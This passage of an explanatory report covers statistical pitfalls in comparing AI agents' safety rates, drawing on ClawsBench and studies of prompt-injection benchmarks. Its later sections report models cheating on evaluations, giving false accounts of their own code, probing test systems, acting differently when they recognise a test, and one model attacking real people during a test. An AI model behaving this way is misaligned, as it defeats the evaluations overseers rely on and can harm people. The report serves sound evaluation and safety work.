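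Some of the 45 tests could never have produced a p-value as low as 0.0011, because the two models differed on too few tasks. Holm's method still counts those tests, which makes the threshold stricter for the rest. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026), a linguistics paper, had the same problem with groups of only a few languages, and points to a method called minP as a remedy. For ClawsBench, an analyst using minP would shuffle the six models' results within each task, recompute all 45 p-values and record the smallest. After thousands of shuffles, the smallest real p-value is significant if no more than 5% of the shuffles produced one at least as small. Under minP, tests that cannot give a small p-value barely tighten the threshold for the others.

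### Who chooses the family

Whoever runs the analysis normally chooses which tests to correct together as a family, and the choice can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues corrected separately within each research question. Counting the separate settings, they had ten families and 210 tests. Each family has at most a 5% chance of containing a false finding, but across ten independent families the chance of at least one could reach 40% if none of the tested differences were real. Their division is reasonable, since the questions differ and the paper states what the families are. But a reader who picks the most striking result from the whole paper has less protection against a false finding than the 5% suggests.

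A seller can abuse the choice of family by making it too small. Suppose someone saw in the ClawsBench results that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed the fewest ordinary tasks, then declared a family of five tests comparing it with each of the other models. The first two thresholds would be 0.0100 and 0.0125, and both reported differences would become significant. The same five tests would have been legitimate if Flash-Lite had been the reference model from the start. But choosing them after seeing the results hides the fact that the analyst had already looked at the ten other pairs.

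Including too many tests in the family can hide a hazard. If a candidate's unsafe-action rate is higher than the current model's with a p-value of 0.002, the result is significant in a family of 15 tests. Adding two measures whose results nobody doubts raises the number of tests to 45, and the result is no longer significant. A developer could raise the number further by including runs in which the models lacked instructions and did almost nothing. Tests on those runs have no chance of finding a difference, but they still count toward the size of the family.

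The best safeguard is to define the family of comparisons before testing and to include every comparison that could have supported the planned claim. For the claim "Our model is safer than its rivals", the family includes all the rivals, all the safety measures the company might have quoted and every setting it tried. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience". Its main claims rested on sixteen tests, of which seven were significant without correction and six after Holm correction. The test that lost significance was a control where no effect was expected.

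Papers apply the principle differently. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects over all 28 pairs of systems, including those it does not display, so that the size of the family cannot depend on which systems do well. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses a separate family for each outcome in its main experiment, across seven models. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) limits its main family to ten comparisons between the paper's own model and outside rivals, and leaves out other comparisons. That did no harm here, because the largest adjusted p-value was below one in a billion and would have remained significant with any plausible family. The same choice would deserve more suspicion if the results were close.

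For a safety test like ClawsBench, correcting for only the 15 comparisons of unsafe-action rates is defensible if the buyer is asking just about safety. A company that would have advertised a win on any of the three measures should correct for all 45 comparisons.

A larger family of comparisons requires fewer extra questions than it seems, if the tester plans for it. Under the sample-size formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), a Bonferroni correction over 40 tests requires about 2.1 times as many questions as a single test for the same power. Going from 15 tests to 45 requires only 18% more. Many published comparisons are too small even without the correction. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 displayed rankings on one leaderboard involved gaps that the benchmark was too small to detect with 80% power.

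### Missing a real hazard

Correcting for multiple comparisons protects buyers from false claims of superiority, but it makes real hazards easier to miss. As calculated earlier, a test of ClawsBench's size has a 55% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 7% and 23% without correction, but only a 12% chance under the strictest threshold for 45 tests. A safety team that applied the same correction to its own warnings would miss most hazards of that size, and it would miss more of them as it tested more models, because the threshold would become stricter.

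The two purposes need different error rates because the mistakes have different consequences. A false claim in an advertisement misleads every customer who relies on it, and the company gains from the error. A false warning usually leads to a further test or a few hours spent reading the failed trials. The table shows how several warning rules would perform in a test of that size if the two models' results were independent.

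| Rule | False alarm rate for an equally safe candidate | Chance of noticing a rise from 7% to 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected over 45 tests | 0.06% | 12% |
| Ordinary 5% test, two-sided | 2.5% | 55% |
| One-sided test at 10% | 10% | 79% |
| One-sided test at 20% | 20% | 89% |

A developer screening five equally safe candidates at the 20% significance level should expect one false alarm. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer look at the model, but not if it leads to automatic rejection. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a useful compromise when the team faces hundreds of possible warnings and cannot follow up every one.

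A warning under a loose rule does not show that the model is less safe. A competitor who published one as proof would be making a promotional claim and should meet the stricter standard. The test plan should therefore set an error rate for each use of the results, and the report should give both raw and adjusted p-values for readers with different purposes.

In non-inferiority tests, correcting for multiple comparisons makes a dangerous model harder to approve. A company needs this correction if it tests five candidates and deploys any that passes. If all five are worse than the baseline by exactly the non-inferiority margin, each has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 12.5%. Holm's procedure limits that chance to 2.5% by requiring the lowest of the five p-values to be at most 0.005 before any candidate can pass. No correction is needed when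 a single candidate must pass all of several tests.

### Why the lowest measured rate is too low

A model can have the lowest measured rate because it is safer, because it was lucky, or both. Each model's measured rate is an unbiased estimate on its own, but choosing the lowest of several favours models that were lucky. The chosen model's measured rate therefore tends to be below its true rate, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

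The six ClawsBench rates average 16.5%. If all six models had this true rate and 41 effective trials each, every measured rate would have a standard error of 5.8 points. On average, the lowest of six independent estimates falls 1.27 standard errors below the true rate, and the highest falls equally far above it. The lowest measured rate would therefore average about 9% and the highest about 24%, close to the observed 7% and 23%. Chance alone would produce a spread of 16 points or more over a third of the time.

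This calculation overstates the spread because all the models faced the same tasks, and a set of difficult traps raises every model's rate together. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest and highest rates would average about 11% and 22%, and a spread of 16 points would occur only about one time in fifteen. So equal models could have produced this ranking by chance, but how likely that is depends on the correlation, which is unreported.

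The bias grows with the number of models. With the same standard error and uncorrelated errors, the lower-scoring of two equally safe models would look about 3 points safer than it is, and the lowest-scoring of 20 would look about 11 points safer. A developer that tries 20 sets of instructions and publishes the best result benefits from the same effect, even if it tests only one model.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much top performance scores are biased upward because ranking models by score favors lucky ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, a score the paper estimates was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86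 points.

Their correction is a modified bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks with replacement, using fewer tasks than the full benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified they drew 268.
2. Rank the models on that sample, and record how far the winner's score there exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by the square root of the sampled share of tasks, because a smaller sample exaggerates the luck. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

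An ordinary bootstrap would draw a full 500 tasks each time and treat the measured gaps between closely matched models as real. Drawing fewer tasks increases the noise until those small gaps no longer determine the order. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the mathematical guarantee is for large numbers of tasks, and 24 safety tasks are too few to rely on it.

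Shrinkage is a simpler correction that pulls every rate towards the average. The ClawsBench rates have a variance of about 54 squared points, and independent sampling error would account for about 34 of them, or 62%. Moving GPT-5.4's rate of 7% 62% of the way to the average of 16.5% gives about 13%. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the result would be about 10%. Both forecasts are rough, but more sensible than 7%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that score better. With 16 test items, shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

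### Retesting the apparent winner

A more reliable remedy is to test the apparent winner again on new tasks. Its luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new rate is unbiased without statistical adjustment. If all six models had a true rate of 16.5%, the apparent winner would average about 9% in the original test and 16.5% in the retest.

Rerunning the original tasks would remove little of the bias. With an intraclass correlation of 0.48 and five trials per task, about 82% of the error in a model's rate comes from which tasks the test happened to include. In the same example, the winner would still average about 10.5% if the tester ran the same 24 tasks again. Testing on new tasks also shows whether earlier tuning carries over. Li and colleagues refined the added instructions on the tasks they used for the main results, and they caution that the gains may be smaller on unseen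 tasks.

The retest should follow a few rules:

- Choose the winner and write down the claim before running any new task.
- Include the model that the winner must beat, under the same conditions. A retest of the winner alone can show that its rate is below a ceiling, but not that it is safer than a rival.
- Report the new result by itself. Pooling it with the first test would bring back part of the bias.
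- Report the retest even if the advantage disappears.

A claim that the winner is safer than one particular rival needs only one comparison in the retest, so no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. To claim that the winner is safer than all five rivals, the retest has to include all five, but it still needs no correction if the winner must beat every one of them.

The original gap is probably larger than the true difference, so the tester should plan the retest around a smaller one. After the stronger of the two shrinkage adjustments above, GPT-5.4's rate is about 13% and the highest rates are about 19%. Detecting that difference would take about 340 tasks with five trials each, compared with 43 for the original gap. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the number needed, but a buyer that cannot run nearly that many tasks should treat the models as tied.

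If the tester cannot write new tasks, they can split the existing ones at random, choose the winner on one half and estimate its rate on the other. This removes the bias but reduces precision. It would be of little use for ClawsBench, which would have only 12 tasks in each half.

### Rank intervals and the tied set

Buyers usually want to know which models might be the safest, and a list of pairwise results does not answer that directly. A rank interval gives all the ranks a model could hold according to the data, with rank 1 for the lowest unsafe-action rate. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build this interval from pairwise tests. For each model, the analyst counts how many others are significantly safer and how many are significantly less safe, after correction. With M models, the interval runs from one plus the first count to M minus the second.

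Suppose four models, A to D, each have 400 independent trials. Holm's procedure on the six pairs distinguishes D from the other three models and A from C, but not A from B or B from C.

| Model | Measured rate | Significantly safer models | Significantly less safe models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | None | C, D | 1 to 2 |
| B | 8% | None | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | 11% | A | D | 2 to 3 |
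| D | 25% | A, B, C | None | 4 |

The tied set contains every model whose interval includes rank 1, here A and B. Model C is excluded because A is significantly safer than C, even though the test cannot separate C from B.

Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the tasks and counting how often each model takes each rank, are unreliable when models are truly tied. In simulations with ties by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals with a 95% target contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while their own intervals did so 98% of the time. When they applied their method to human preferences among 45 chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, but six models could each have been as high as second. Good data can thus reduce the tied set to a single model while the order below it remains uncertain.

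A correction for multiple comparisons can cover one model at a time or all the models together. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calls the first guarantee marginal and the second simultaneous. The simultaneous guarantee produces wider intervals, but only it remains valid for a statement about a model that the analyst picked after seeing the ranking. A less strict correction is enough for building a tied set. If the analyst drops a model only when another is significantly safer, the truly safest model can be dropped only because of a false finding in one of its own comparisons. With six models, correcting for the five comparisons that involve each model is therefore enough to keep the safest one in the set with 95% confidence.

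In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) computed marginal intervals for the ranks of ten models on ten types of request. They highlight Grok-4, whose interval for highly specific requests contains only first place. But on average up to five of the 100 intervals could miss the true rank, so the highlighted result needs a simultaneous interval. Their analysis by length of request does use simultaneous intervals. Among five older models, GPT-4-1106 was alone in first place for requests of up to about 240 tokens (word fragments). Above 1,127 tokens, all five models were tied, with intervals from 1 to 5, so a buyer whose staff submit long documents could not have relied on the ranking for short requests.

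The unit of analysis matters as much for ranking many models as it does for a single interval. On the knowledge test MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini found that 15 models were clearly separated when they treated every answer as independent. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the rank intervals widened and any of three models could have ranked fourth. When they ignored differences in accuracy below 2 percentage points, the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used. A buyer can use such a margin to keep a model in the tied set unless it is shown to be worse by an amount that matters.

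Some reports group models into tiers, and the leading tier may be larger than the tied set. Xu and colleagues put 13 of 173 models in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified. Their rule starts with the top model and keeps adding the next one as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one position. In the four-model example, C would join the leading tier because A, B and C could all be second, even though the test results rule out C as the safest. Their intervals are at the 80% level and would be wider at 95%. A buyer can find the candidates for first place by checking which intervals include rank 1.

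On ClawsBench, no pair of models differs significantly after the published correction, so every rank interval runs from 1 to 6 and the tied set contains all six models. An analysis designed only to find the tied set might exclude some of them. With only 24 tasks, Hsu's method rules out a model if its rate is more than about 2.4 standard errors above the lowest. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is about 2.2 standard errors above GPT-5.4 if their results are independent, and about 3.0 if the correlation is 0.5. Until someone calculates the correlation from the task-level results, a buyer has no statistical reason to exclude any of the six.

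## Errors that the confidence interval leaves out

Even a correctly computed confidence interval leaves out bias, which is error that would recur each time someone repeated the test. A bias that affects one model more than another can make equally safe models score differently or hide a real difference in safety.

If a flaw in the test creates a false gap between two models, running more trials makes that gap look more convincing. Suppose both models would take an unsafe action in 10% of real situations, but the flaw adds 3 percentage points to one model's measured rate. The measured difference would be statistically significant about 16% of the time with 200 independent trials per model, and more than 99% of the time with 5,000.

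The analyst can at least calculate how large a bias would overturn the result. In the rough comparison of GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the uncorrected interval for the difference ran from about 2 to 30 points, so correcting for a bias of about 2 points in GPT-5.4's favour would bring zero into the interval. Many of the biases below are larger than 2 points.

### The harness

Li and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on OpenClaw and on Gemini CLI, Google's own harness. The model's unsafe-action rate was 18% on OpenClaw and 48% on Gemini CLI when it had instructions for using the office software but not the prompt with the safety rules. When it had both, the rates were 23% and 33%. The 30-point gap between harnesses in the first comparison is nearly twice the 16-point spread across the six models on OpenClaw.

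Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how the harnesses restrict the agent. OpenClaw blocks shell commands by default and allows only six without special approval, while Gemini CLI allows actions by default (a fail-open design). Developers' own harnesses are not always riskier, since with full instructions, the rates on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were within 3 points of those on OpenClaw.

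A buyer cannot subtract one supplier's published rate from another's if the two used different harnesses. Running every candidate on one harness solves that problem, but the ranking may hold only for that harness, so the buyer should test on the one its staff will use, with the same permissions. A developer who wants to make a claim about several harnesses has to run both models on each and check whether the gap between the models changes. Detecting a change in the gap takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a gap of the same size on one harness, because the change is a difference between two uncertain gaps.

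### The wording of the tasks

Small wording changes can also shift the results. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed the tools in three published tests of whether agents resist attacks, but kept the task, the harmful action and the scoring rule the same. In Agent Security Bench, for example, they changed the name of a malicious tool from DNSPoisoning to DNSConfiguration. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in two of the tests before and after the renaming.

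| Test | Change to tool names | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Threatening words removed | 36.7% to 48.3% | 20.9% to 34.1% |
| MCPTox | Threatening words added | 32.0% to 21.0% | 9.0% to 4.9% |

In the third test, AgentDojo, adding threatening words changed the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini by only half a point, but the model's success rate on ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool fell by 5.4 points.

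Rewording may change the gap between models less than it changes the rates themselves. On Agent Security Bench, the gap between the two models was 15.8 points with the original names and 14.3 with the neutral ones. On MCPTox it shrank from 23.0 to 16.1. A ceiling test compares one model's rate with a fixed limit, so the shift cannot partly cancel out as it can between two models. If the limit were 30%, Claude Haiku 4.5's measured rate would be well below it with the original names and above it with the neutral ones. The neutral names are probably the better guide, since a real attacker has no reason to name a tool DNSPoisoning.

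Removing alarming words is not enough to make a test neutral. When Karamchandani and colleagues gave the MCPTox tools harmless names that matched the threatening ones in length and form, attacks on GPT-5-mini still fell by 8.5 of the 11 points. A tester should therefore write each task in two or three ways and count the versions of a task as one cluster when computing the error. Running one version twice also helps. In MCPTox, two runs with identical names gave estimates about 2 points apart for GPT-5-mini, so a shift of that size may be chance.

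### Inability mistaken for care

A low unsafe-action rate can be a sign of incompetence. In ClawsBench, models running on OpenClaw without the added instructions had near-zero unsafe-action rates, but between 39% and 65% of those runs ended within three steps, and no model safely completed more than 2% of its safety trials.

Li and colleagues show this by also reporting a safe completion rate, the share of safety trials that score at least 0.8. To reach that score, the agent must do most of the job without breaking the rule. The last column below is 100% minus both rates, and it covers refusals, failures and partly finished work. All the models had full instructions on OpenClaw.

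| Model | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 26% | 51% |

The three models with unsafe-action rates of 23% differ in how often they completed trials safely. Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed about two trials for every unsafe one, while Flash-Lite safely completed barely more than one. A buyer who saw only the unsafe-action rates would have had no reason to prefer Opus.

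GPT-5.4's low rate is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to the 39 runs that the model abandoned after the warning about authentication, but those refusals probably explain only a small part. Even if all 39 were among the 120 safety trials behind the 7%, excluding them would raise the rate only to about 10% (roughly 8 of 81). On Codex, the model continued after the same warning, and its unsafe-action rate was still within 3 percentage points of the OpenClaw figure, though other differences between the harnesses could have offset the effect. The 52% of trials with neither outcome are a stronger reason for doubt, because some of them might have ended in harm if the agent had got further.

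An agent can also pass a test because it never reaches the malicious instruction planted in a document or email. In all 7,224 ClawsBench runs, only one agent explicitly recognised such an instruction as an attack. Li and colleagues describe all other resistance as incidental, because the agents did not reach the planted text. Testers should therefore check the log to confirm that a model opened the document or message containing the instruction before crediting the model with resisting it.

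For a release decision, the developer can set a non-inferiority margin for safe completions as well as for unsafe actions, so that a new model cannot pass by doing less work.

### Mistakes in grading

Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether each trial was unsafe. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe trials that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe trials that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, then

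observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true harm rate of 2% is measured as 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 6.7%, and a true rate of 4% is measured as about 8.4%. The second model is twice as unsafe, but its measured rate is only a quarter higher. For the safer model, nearly three-quarters of the flagged trials are false alarms. When harm is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because almost all the trials are safe and the grader could wrongly flag any of them.

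Grader errors also shrink the measured difference between the models from 2 points to 1.7. In general, they multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. This makes a non-inferiority test too easy to pass, so a developer who wants to rule out a true increase of 2 points has to set the margin on the observed rates at 1.7.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

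p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Errors in the estimates used for the correction carry over into the corrected rate. In this example, an error of one point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by slightly more than one point, which could change the result of a ceiling test at 3%. The error matters much less when comparing two models, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for both, because it then shifts both corrected rates and largely cancels in the difference.

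If the grader is less accurate for one model, the error no longer cancels. Two invented cases show what can happen:

| Case | Model | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | A | 4% | 90% | 95% | 8.4% |
| | B | 4% | 90% | 90% | 13.2% |
| Hidden gap | A | 4% | 90% | 95% | 8.4% |
| | B | 8% | 45% | 95% | 8.2% |

With 500 independent trials per model, the interval for the false gap would run from about 1 to 9 points, and most readers would take that as evidence that B is less safe. In the second case, B is twice as unsafe as A but looks slightly safer.

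A grader may treat models differently because they describe their actions differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating and at first blamed bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had given a false account of the numbers in its own code. A grader that relies on the agent's account would miss more harm from a model that misreports its work. The scoring rule can also favour one model's style over another's. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent uses the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Karamchandani and colleagues found a refusal in 5% to 28% of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful.

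ClawsBench avoids this dependence because a program does the scoring. Such a program gives the same result every time, but its scoring rule can still be wrong. Karamchandani and colleagues checked their own scoring program for MCPTox against published labels and found a sensitivity of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%. A grader that accurate would measure true rates of 2% and 4% as 2.6% and 4.5%.

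When a test flags few trials, the remedy that takes the least work is to have people read every flagged trial. At an observed rate of 6.7%, they would read 67 transcripts per 1,000 trials. This removes the false alarms, so the only remaining grader error is missed harm. To estimate the missed harm, people should also read a random sample of each model's unflagged trials, without knowing which model produced them. A tester who measures specificity instead of reading every flagged trial needs about 450 safe trials per model to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, and more if the trials come from a small number of tasks. The interval for a corrected rate should include the uncertainty in these estimates.

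### Ambiguous policies

Even a perfect grader has to apply a rule, and some rules have more than one reasonable reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines τ²-bench, in which agents handle customer requests under a written company policy and the benchmark accepts one outcome as correct. In the airline section, one clause forbids changes to basic economy flights and another lets passengers change cabin on any booking. The policy does not settle whether an agent may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. Some agents did this and others refused, and both choices were defensible.

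Cao found that gaps of this kind affected seven of the 50 airline tasks.

| Model | Success on the seven affected tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

Leaving out the seven tasks widens GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The variance between repeated trials was also 1.62 times as high on the affected tasks.

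The exact size of GPT-5's penalty is uncertain. If each task counts as one observation, the penalty is only about two standard errors. Cao also confirmed the gaps only on tasks where at least one trial had failed, which lowers the average for that group. The evidence that the tasks were flawed is stronger, because the developers of the next version, τ³-bench, revised all seven without knowing of Cao's work. They revised 29 of the 50 tasks, and Cao calculates that a random selection of 29 would include all seven only 1.6% of the time. The revision settled the upgrade question in opposite ways in two tasks and left the policy unchanged.

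ClawsBench has a similar conflict. One of its added safety rules tells the agent to reject overrides embedded in documents, but the client contracts task requires the agent to obey a legal hold found in a document. On Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the hold, classified it as an embedded override and amended all five contracts. On OpenClaw, the same model never violated the hold. The action can fairly be counted as unsafe because the contracts changed without permission, but clearer instructions might fix the problem more easily than switching models would.

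Cao recommends two checks. Before the test, a reviewer checks each clause for cases it does not cover, unstated assumptions and conflicts with other clauses. After the test, the reviewer asks whether a competent employee could have defended the action in each failed trial. The first check found all 17 gaps that Cao reports. Doing that check before testing also prevents a seller from finding ambiguity only in the tasks that its own model failed.

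Some gaps are harmless. The two that Cao found in the retail section affected no results because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions.

### Loopholes in the tasks

A model can also earn a good score in a way the tester didn't intend, for example by finding the answer online. When judging a test's validity, NIST counts this as cheating whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score no longer measures what the tester wanted to know. NIST also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. On a safety test, this could favour the least trustworthy candidate.

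NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. CAISI found that at least 0.3% of runs on the cybersecurity test Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified succeeded through contamination. Rates that low could not explain a gap of several points, but they are lower bounds, and other tests have larger problems. NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks.

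In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in its own cybersecurity tests. It found that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. The kinds of cheating varied widely between models. Asking the models afterwards was a poor check, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

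Scores based only on results can miss a model's attempts to probe the test system. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 made 1,471 direct calls to services inside the test system when it ran on Codex, compared with 25 when it ran on OpenClaw. Li and colleagues class these calls as probing, but they don't affect the score. A buyer who considers such probing dangerous has to count it separately.

Testers therefore need to read the transcripts, and they should examine every candidate equally closely. CAISI has several language models review each run and rate how confident they are, from 1 to 10, that it involved cheating. It reports a detection when the average is 5 or more. AISI also uses an automated monitor, but because the monitor may miss some cases, staff review the transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results.

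### Models that recognise the test

The remaining bias comes from models that behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In December 2026, AISI warned that several of the properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

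A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

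More trials do not remove the error that arises when models recognise a test, because the clues that reveal it, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy mailbox, are present in every trial. Suppose two models each take an unsafe action in 10% of real situations but in only 2% of those they believe to be tests. If the first model recognises 60% of the trials as tests, its measured rate will settle at 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. If the second recognises only 20%, its rate will settle at 8.4%. More trials would narrow the intervals around these figures without moving them closer to the real rate of 10%. New tasks written in the same style would give the same result.

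Models can differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. peralice put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, then added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line doubled the gap between them, from 23 to 46 percentage points. peralice calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single environment.

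Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose, so comparing models on such tests could make those models look less safe than they are.

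A buyer should not dismiss a bad result just because the model thought the situation was artificial. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

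A tester can look for this bias by running the same tasks with and without an obvious sign that they are a test, and comparing how much each candidate's behavior changes. If one changes much more than another, the measured gap between them is poor evidence of how they differ in real use. Finding no such difference is less informative, because a model that already treats nearly every trial as a likely test may have the same rate with or without the sign, even if treating trials this way affects everything it does. Making the tasks harder to tell apart from real work is more useful. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method, in which the developer removes identifying details from real conversations in a recent deployment and runs the candidate model on them before release.

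## Choosing among models that remain tied

When a supplier is withdrawing the model a company uses, the company has to choose a replacement by a deadline, even if the safety test could not separate the candidates. Several rules for choosing on inconclusive evidence can lead to different choices from the same data, so the test plan should name the rule before anyone sees the results.

### Checking the ceiling first

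Tied candidates may all be too dangerous to deploy, so the company should apply the ceiling test to each one before choosing among them. The examples below use two of the six ClawsBench models, both running on OpenClaw with full instructions.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | 7% (0% to 15%) | 13% (3% to 27%) |
| Safe completion rate | 41% (27% to 55%) | 48% (32% to 64%) |

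If the ceiling is 10%, neither model passes and the company should deploy neither, although GPT-5.4's measured rate is only 7%. If it is 20%, only GPT-5.4 passes, so the company can choose it without ranking the two. If it is 30%, both pass and the company needs a rule for choosing between them.

No model could have met a 10% ceiling on this test, because even one with no unsafe actions on 24 tasks has an upper limit of about 12%. A company that needs a ceiling that low has to run more tasks, retest without the permissions that make the harm possible, or leave the work to people. A model already in service should have to meet the same ceiling as its possible replacements.

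The rest of this section assumes a ceiling of 30%. The main rules then give these answers:

| Rule | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|
| Keep the current model unless another is shown to be safer | Whichever model the company already uses |
| Take the lowest measured rate | GPT-5.4 |
| Minimise expected harm | GPT-5.4, unless switching is expensive or its failures are about twice as costly |
| Minimise the largest average loss | GPT-5.4 if the tests cover nearly all the work, otherwise a split |
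| Treat the models as equal and compare other qualities | Claude Sonnet 4.6, if usefulness comes first |
| Buy more evidence | About 40 more tasks, in the example worked below |

### Keeping the current model unless another is shown to be safer

For this pair, the interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 20 points if the two results are independent, so the test does not show that either model is safer. Companies already using Sonnet or GPT-5.4 would therefore each keep their current model, even though they have the same evidence. A company buying its first assistant cannot use the rule to choose.

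There can be good reasons to favour the current model, such as its record in real use and its users' familiarity with how it behaves. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, accept that the burden of proof can reasonably fall on a new treatment when the standard one is known to work well. They thought this argument was weak in the spring of 2020, when doctors had put together the standard care for Covid-19 in an emergency. An assistant that a company installed last quarter after a short trial is closer to that emergency care than to a drug with decades of use.

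The best argument for a strict test is that it deters suppliers from submitting bad candidates. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a regulator facing companies that know their own products are bad but would profit from approval. If a trial costs $20,000 and approval is worth $400,000, a company with a useless product will still pay for the trial whenever its chance of passing is above 5%. A test that useless products pass less than 5% of the time deters these companies, while a rule that accepts whatever looks better would let their products through about half the time. Regulators, and buyers who rely on suppliers' own test results, therefore have a reason to demand strong evidence, but the argument is weak for a company that picked two well-known models and tested both itself.

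In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) gives three objections to using significance tests to choose medical treatments. The theory behind these tests gives no reason for holding one kind of error to 5% while allowing 10% to 20% for the other. The tests limit how often errors occur but don't account for how much harm they do. They also suit a choice between two options, and statisticians have struggled to extend them sensibly to more. Manski (2019) had already argued in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* that decision theory should replace hypothesis tests for this purpose.

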